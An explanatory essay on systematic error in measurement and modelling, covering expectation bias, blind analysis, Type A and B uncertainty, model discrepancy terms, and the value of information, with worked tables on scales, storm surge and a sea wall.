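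Both checks suggest that the error is in the proton-counting beam experiments, but neither is precise enough to settle the matter. Alternatively, about one neutron in 90 may decay without producing a proton. Bottle experiments would record those neutrons as lost, while beam experiments would miss their decays, so both measurements could be accurate. CERN Courier reports that other studies have largely excluded this explanation. Physicists hope that new results, and perhaps satellite counts of neutrons at different altitudes, will resolve the question.

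### Hiding the answer from the experimenter

Two methods are not independent if the second team knows the first team's result. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property that their theory predicted would be 1. They got 1.02 ± 0.10, though the correct value is about 2. Samuel Barnett had independently measured 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of their result, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

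Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* collects cases in which physicists' expectations biased their results, including measurements of the speed of light that clustered around one value for years and then jumped to another, often many error bars away. The physicist Peter Galison suggests that Einstein and de Haas corrected the errors that pushed their result above the expected value of 1 and left alone those that pushed it below. An honest experimenter can do this by searching harder for mistakes when a result looks wrong.

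Henrion and Fischhoff found signs of the same habit in one set of measurements whose error bars were too wide instead of too narrow. Physicists were comparing the ohm kept by the US National Bureau of Standards with the ohm as defined, so the ratio of the two should have been 1. Given the stated errors, there was only a 1 in 200 chance that the results would be so close to 1.

Blind analysis keeps researchers' expectations from biasing a result by hiding the answer until the work is finished. William Fairbank's group measured charges of −0.343 and +0.328 of an electron's charge on small metal spheres, which matched the one-third charges of quarks. The group then added an unknown random number to its data and repeated the calculations before removing it. This time the charges were 0.189 and 0.253, which matched no major theory.

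NIST, the American standards institute, also used blinding when it measured the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. Results from different laboratories differ by about one part in 10,000, more than their error bars can explain. Stephan Schlamminger's team spent ten years repeating a French experiment from 2007, using data scrambled by a number that a colleague kept secret. When Schlamminger opened the envelope containing the number in July 2024, he realized that the new value would not match the French one. After further analysis, the team reported in April 2026 that it was 0.0235 percent lower. Blinding makes it unlikely that the team steered its result toward the expected answer, but it cannot show which experiment is wrong.

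How an error changes with the setup can help identify its source. NIST measured the gravitational twist on its apparatus with copper masses and with sapphire masses, which produced less than half the twist. It measured each in two modes, one that let the apparatus turn and one that used a voltage to hold it still. Kumar (2026) compared the modes in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*. If one mode were miscalibrated by a fixed percentage, the gap between the modes would be less than half as large for sapphire. The gaps were 1.4 to 2.0 trillionths of a newton-metre for copper and 2.1 for sapphire. A constant stray twist fits these numbers much better than a calibration error, although Kumar had only four gaps to compare.

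### Allowing for the error that remains

Experimenters who cannot find or remove a bias can still widen their interval to allow for it. The standard rules are in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide by the JCGM, an international committee on measurement. The guide separates Type A evaluations of uncertainty, which use the scatter of repeated observations, from Type B evaluations, which use other knowledge. JCGM's *Type B evaluation of measurement uncertainty* lists examples of such knowledge, including a calibration certificate, an instrument's tendency to drift, and limits learned from experience.

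The types describe how the experimenter arrived at a number, and do not correspond exactly to random and systematic error. The guide expresses uncertainties of both types as standard deviations and, if they are independent, combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

For example, a laboratory weighs a sample 100 times, and the readings have a standard deviation of 1 milligram, so the Type A uncertainty of their average is 0.1 milligrams. The scale's maker guarantees that each reading is within 1 milligram of the true weight. To use that guarantee, the laboratory must decide how likely each possible error within that limit is. The intervals below extend two combined standard uncertainties on either side of the average.

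| Judgement about the scale's bias | Type B uncertainty (mg) | Interval (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | ±0.2 |
| Within 1 mg, and small values are likelier | 0.41 | ±0.8 |
| Within 1 mg, and all values are equally likely | 0.58 | ±1.2 |
| Within 2 mg because the scale may have drifted, and all values are equally likely | 1.15 | ±2.3 |

With 10,000 weighings instead of 100, the last three intervals would shrink by less than 3 percent. The choice of row changes the interval far more, and the readings do not determine which row to use. The JCGM guide describes a Type B uncertainty as a degree of belief and warns that unrecognized effects cannot be included in the uncertainty. If the laboratory has never considered that its samples absorb moisture from the air, no row in the table allows for it.

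Past errors are some guide to how large the allowance for systematic error should be. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used records of old measurements and forecasts to estimate how overconfident experts tend to be. In his model, the true standard deviation is larger than the stated one by a factor that varies from case to case. For physical measurements, the model gives about a 25 percent chance that a new measurement lies more than two stated standard deviations from the old one, compared with 5 percent if the error bars were right. To contain 95 percent of new measurements, an interval would have to be nearly twice as wide as the usual one.

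Forecasts of population and energy use were worse, with a corresponding chance of almost 50 percent. Among nearly 400 projections of what American energy demand would be in 1990, those made in 1987 were generally more accurate than those made in 1983. But the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the later projections were just as overconfident.

CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, multiplies the uncertainties of its sixteen measurements of the gravitational constant by 3.9. If the original error bars were right, a standard measure of the disagreement among the measurements would be about 15, but Kumar calculates 196. The factor of 3.9 brings every measurement within two enlarged standard deviations of the recommended value. Two other common formulas would give factors of 3.5 and 3.6. All three methods estimate the size of the error from the disagreement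 among the sixteen results, so none would detect a bias that all the experiments share.

### The model discrepancy term

Computer models need a similar allowance because they can be wrong even with the best possible inputs. The usual one is the discrepancy term, an unknown curve added to the model's output, which Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) proposed in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*. In the simple machine example, it stood for the work lost to friction. Analysts describe the curve with two main numbers, its typical size and how quickly it changes with the inputs. Where there are observations, the data largely determine the discrepancy. Farther away, the interval widens at a rate that depends mostly on how quickly the curve changes.

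For example, a computer model might use a storm's wind speed to predict how high the storm will push the sea. Engineers think the model is typically wrong by 0.5 metres, and they have one precise check, at a wind speed of 30 metres per second. The table gives the standard deviation of the model's error after that check, first if they think the error changes over about 10 metres per second of wind, then if they think it changes over about 40. The calculation uses a common formula in which the correlation between the errors at two wind speeds falls along a bell curve as the speeds move apart.

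| Wind speed (metres per second) | Error changes quickly | Error changes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 35 | 0.24 m | 0.06 m |
| 40 | 0.40 m | 0.12 m |
| 50 | 0.50 m | 0.24 m |

At 50 metres per second, one judgement gives an interval twice as wide as the other. Records of ordinary storms might help the engineers choose between the two judgements, but only if the model's error behaves the same way in extreme storms.

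*Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* follows Kennedy and O'Hagan and separates three sources of uncertainty: the inputs, the limited number of simulation runs, and the discrepancy between the model and the real system. More runs reduce only the second. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) adds that the method can give unreasonable values for a model's inputs, but its predictions of the real system's behaviour are more robust, as with the simple machine.

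A discrepancy term, like a Type B uncertainty, widens the interval but moves the estimate closer to the truth only if there is evidence about the direction of the error. An analyst who cannot justify a distribution for the error can state only its limits, as in a p-box. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty unquantified*, argue that examining the sources of uncertainty is valuable even if it does not produce a number.

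### More runs or more evidence

Once analysts have a rough idea of the possible bias, they can compare it with the sampling error and decide what to improve. In the first row of the table, the sampling error is 0.1 and the bias is 1. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Change | Sampling error | Bias | Total error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 | 1.005 | |
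| A hundred times as many runs | 0.01 | 1 | 1.00005 | 0.5% |
| Half the bias | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 49% |
| Half the bias and a tenth as many runs | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% |

The last row shows that an analyst could do nine-tenths fewer runs, use the freed resources to gather better evidence, and still end up with a much smaller total error. Once the sampling error is a third of the bias, even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the total error by only about 5 percent.

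Analysts usually begin looking for the most useful evidence with a sensitivity analysis, varying one input at a time to see how much the result changes. The National Academies recommend this to find the inputs most worth improving, and point out that analysts must weigh the resources needed to reduce epistemic uncertainty against the consequences of leaving it in place.

That comparison depends on the decision. The engineers of the 4-metre sea wall think the yearly chance of overtopping is equally likely to be 4, 1 or 0.25 percent. If a flood costs $100 million, the expected loss is $4 million, $1 million or $250,000 a year, for an average of $1.75 million. Raising the wall enough to make flooding negligible would cost $2 million a year, so on average it isn't worth doing.

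If the engineers could first learn which chance is right, they would raise the wall only in the 4 percent case. Their average cost would fall from $1.75 million to about $1.08 million a year, so the knowledge would be worth about $670,000 a year. More simulation runs would make the $1.75 million estimate more precise but would not change the decision.

Overconfidence can hide this value. Engineers who had ruled out the 4 percent case would see no reason to raise the wall or pay for evidence, since their decision would be the same in both remaining cases. Hammitt and Shlyakhter conclude that in many risk problems, analysts who underestimate their uncertainty also underestimate the value of new information. They add that this is not a general law, and give an example in which overconfidence makes information look more valuable than it is.

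Years without floods can provide good evidence. Under the engineers' model, fifty years of tide gauge records would typically favour the right one of the two higher chances by more than 15 to 1, even if the sea never came near the top of the wall. But this works only if ordinary years and dangerous ones follow the same pattern. If a rarer kind of storm causes most of the danger, as in the earlier example with two kinds of year, the engineers would do better to look for traces of old floods, such as layers of sand in coastal marshes, which can date from long before the gauge's records began.
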